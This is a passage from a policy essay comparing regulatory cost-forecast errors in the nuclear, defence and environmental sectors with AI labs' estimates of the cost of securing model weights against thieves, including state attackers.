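The imbalance is modest. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, at least 12 of 18 errors would be overestimates about 12% of the time. Other surveys of such studies also find more overestimates, so the pattern is probably real, although the surveys may share some rules.

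The reasons for the errors matter more for AI security than their number. Total costs were often lower than forecast because the rules achieved less than expected, partly because some companies didn't fully comply. Suppose a regulator expects 100 factories to install a $1 million filter, and only 70 do. The total cost is $70 million instead of $100 million, even though the forecast price per filter was exactly right. For environmental and workplace safety rules in the sample, forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution or risk removed were too low about as often as they were too high.

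So a regulator shouldn't automatically assume that a lab's estimate of the cost of SL4 is inflated. If SL4 later turned out to be cheap, the regulator would also need to check whether the labs had really built it. But unexpected inventions sometimes made compliance cheaper too, and that could easily happen with security. For example, better chips for confidential computing could replace some of the restrictions that slow researchers down.

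The study covers estimates of the rules' costs in general, so these results don't show that industry's own forecasts ran high. But agencies often get their figures from the companies they regulate. *Do Regulatory Agencies Overestimate the Compliance Costs of Their Regulations?*, a paper sent to the White House budget office, lists self-reporting as an incentive to overestimate and warns that outsiders often can't check the data because they are confidential. A lab's estimate of how much security would slow its research has both problems. The nuclear industry's forecasts haven't been tested either, since GAO did not compare NEI's figures with what plants later spent.

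### How far the comparison goes

A nuclear plant's defenders know more than AI labs do about what they are guarding and who might attack it. Reactors don't move, their vital equipment changes slowly, and analysts can study decades of bombings and armed assaults. Even so, the US Government Accountability Office found that intelligence on threats to nuclear plants in particular was very limited, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to extrapolate from attacks on other targets. AI labs guard assets that may be far more valuable next year, against intruders who try to leave no trace. Labs therefore have more room to misjudge threats in their own favour than the nuclear industry's trade group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, had, though this doesn't show that they do so.

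The enemy exemption would let AI labs ignore OC4 and OC5 attackers, which are the hardest part of their security problem. A nuclear plant that can ignore foreign militaries still has to prepare for terrorists, its main concern, and the armed forces do defend Florida against invasion. No army protects a company's servers from a foreign intelligence service. The government-responsibility objection is therefore weaker for labs than for power plants, at least until a government offers to guard the servers, for instance in the SL5 data centres that Nevo proposes.

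Defence contractors can often recover part of their security costs through the prices they charge the Pentagon. A frontier lab would have to recover most of them from ordinary customers, who may prefer a cheaper rival. Contractors can also threaten to stop working for the government, and the Pentagon took that threat seriously. A lab subject to a general law has no similar option except moving abroad.

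The Pentagon also bears much of the loss itself, whether a contractor loses military secrets or contractors leave or raise their prices because of certification. Its decision that certification isn't worth the cost is therefore better evidence of a real cost problem than a similar retreat by a lab, since much of the damage from a theft at a lab would fall on other people. The Pentagon may have misjudged the balance or given in to political pressure, but it had less to gain from understating the danger than a lab would.

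Neither industry has anything like an open-weight developer. Power companies don't want to give away reactor fuel, and contractors don't plan to publish the drawings they hold for the Pentagon. Both can dispute how much protection is reasonable, but they accept that there is something to protect. A company that intends to publish its weights disputes that there is, so we can't infer from these cases how it would behave if security cost less.
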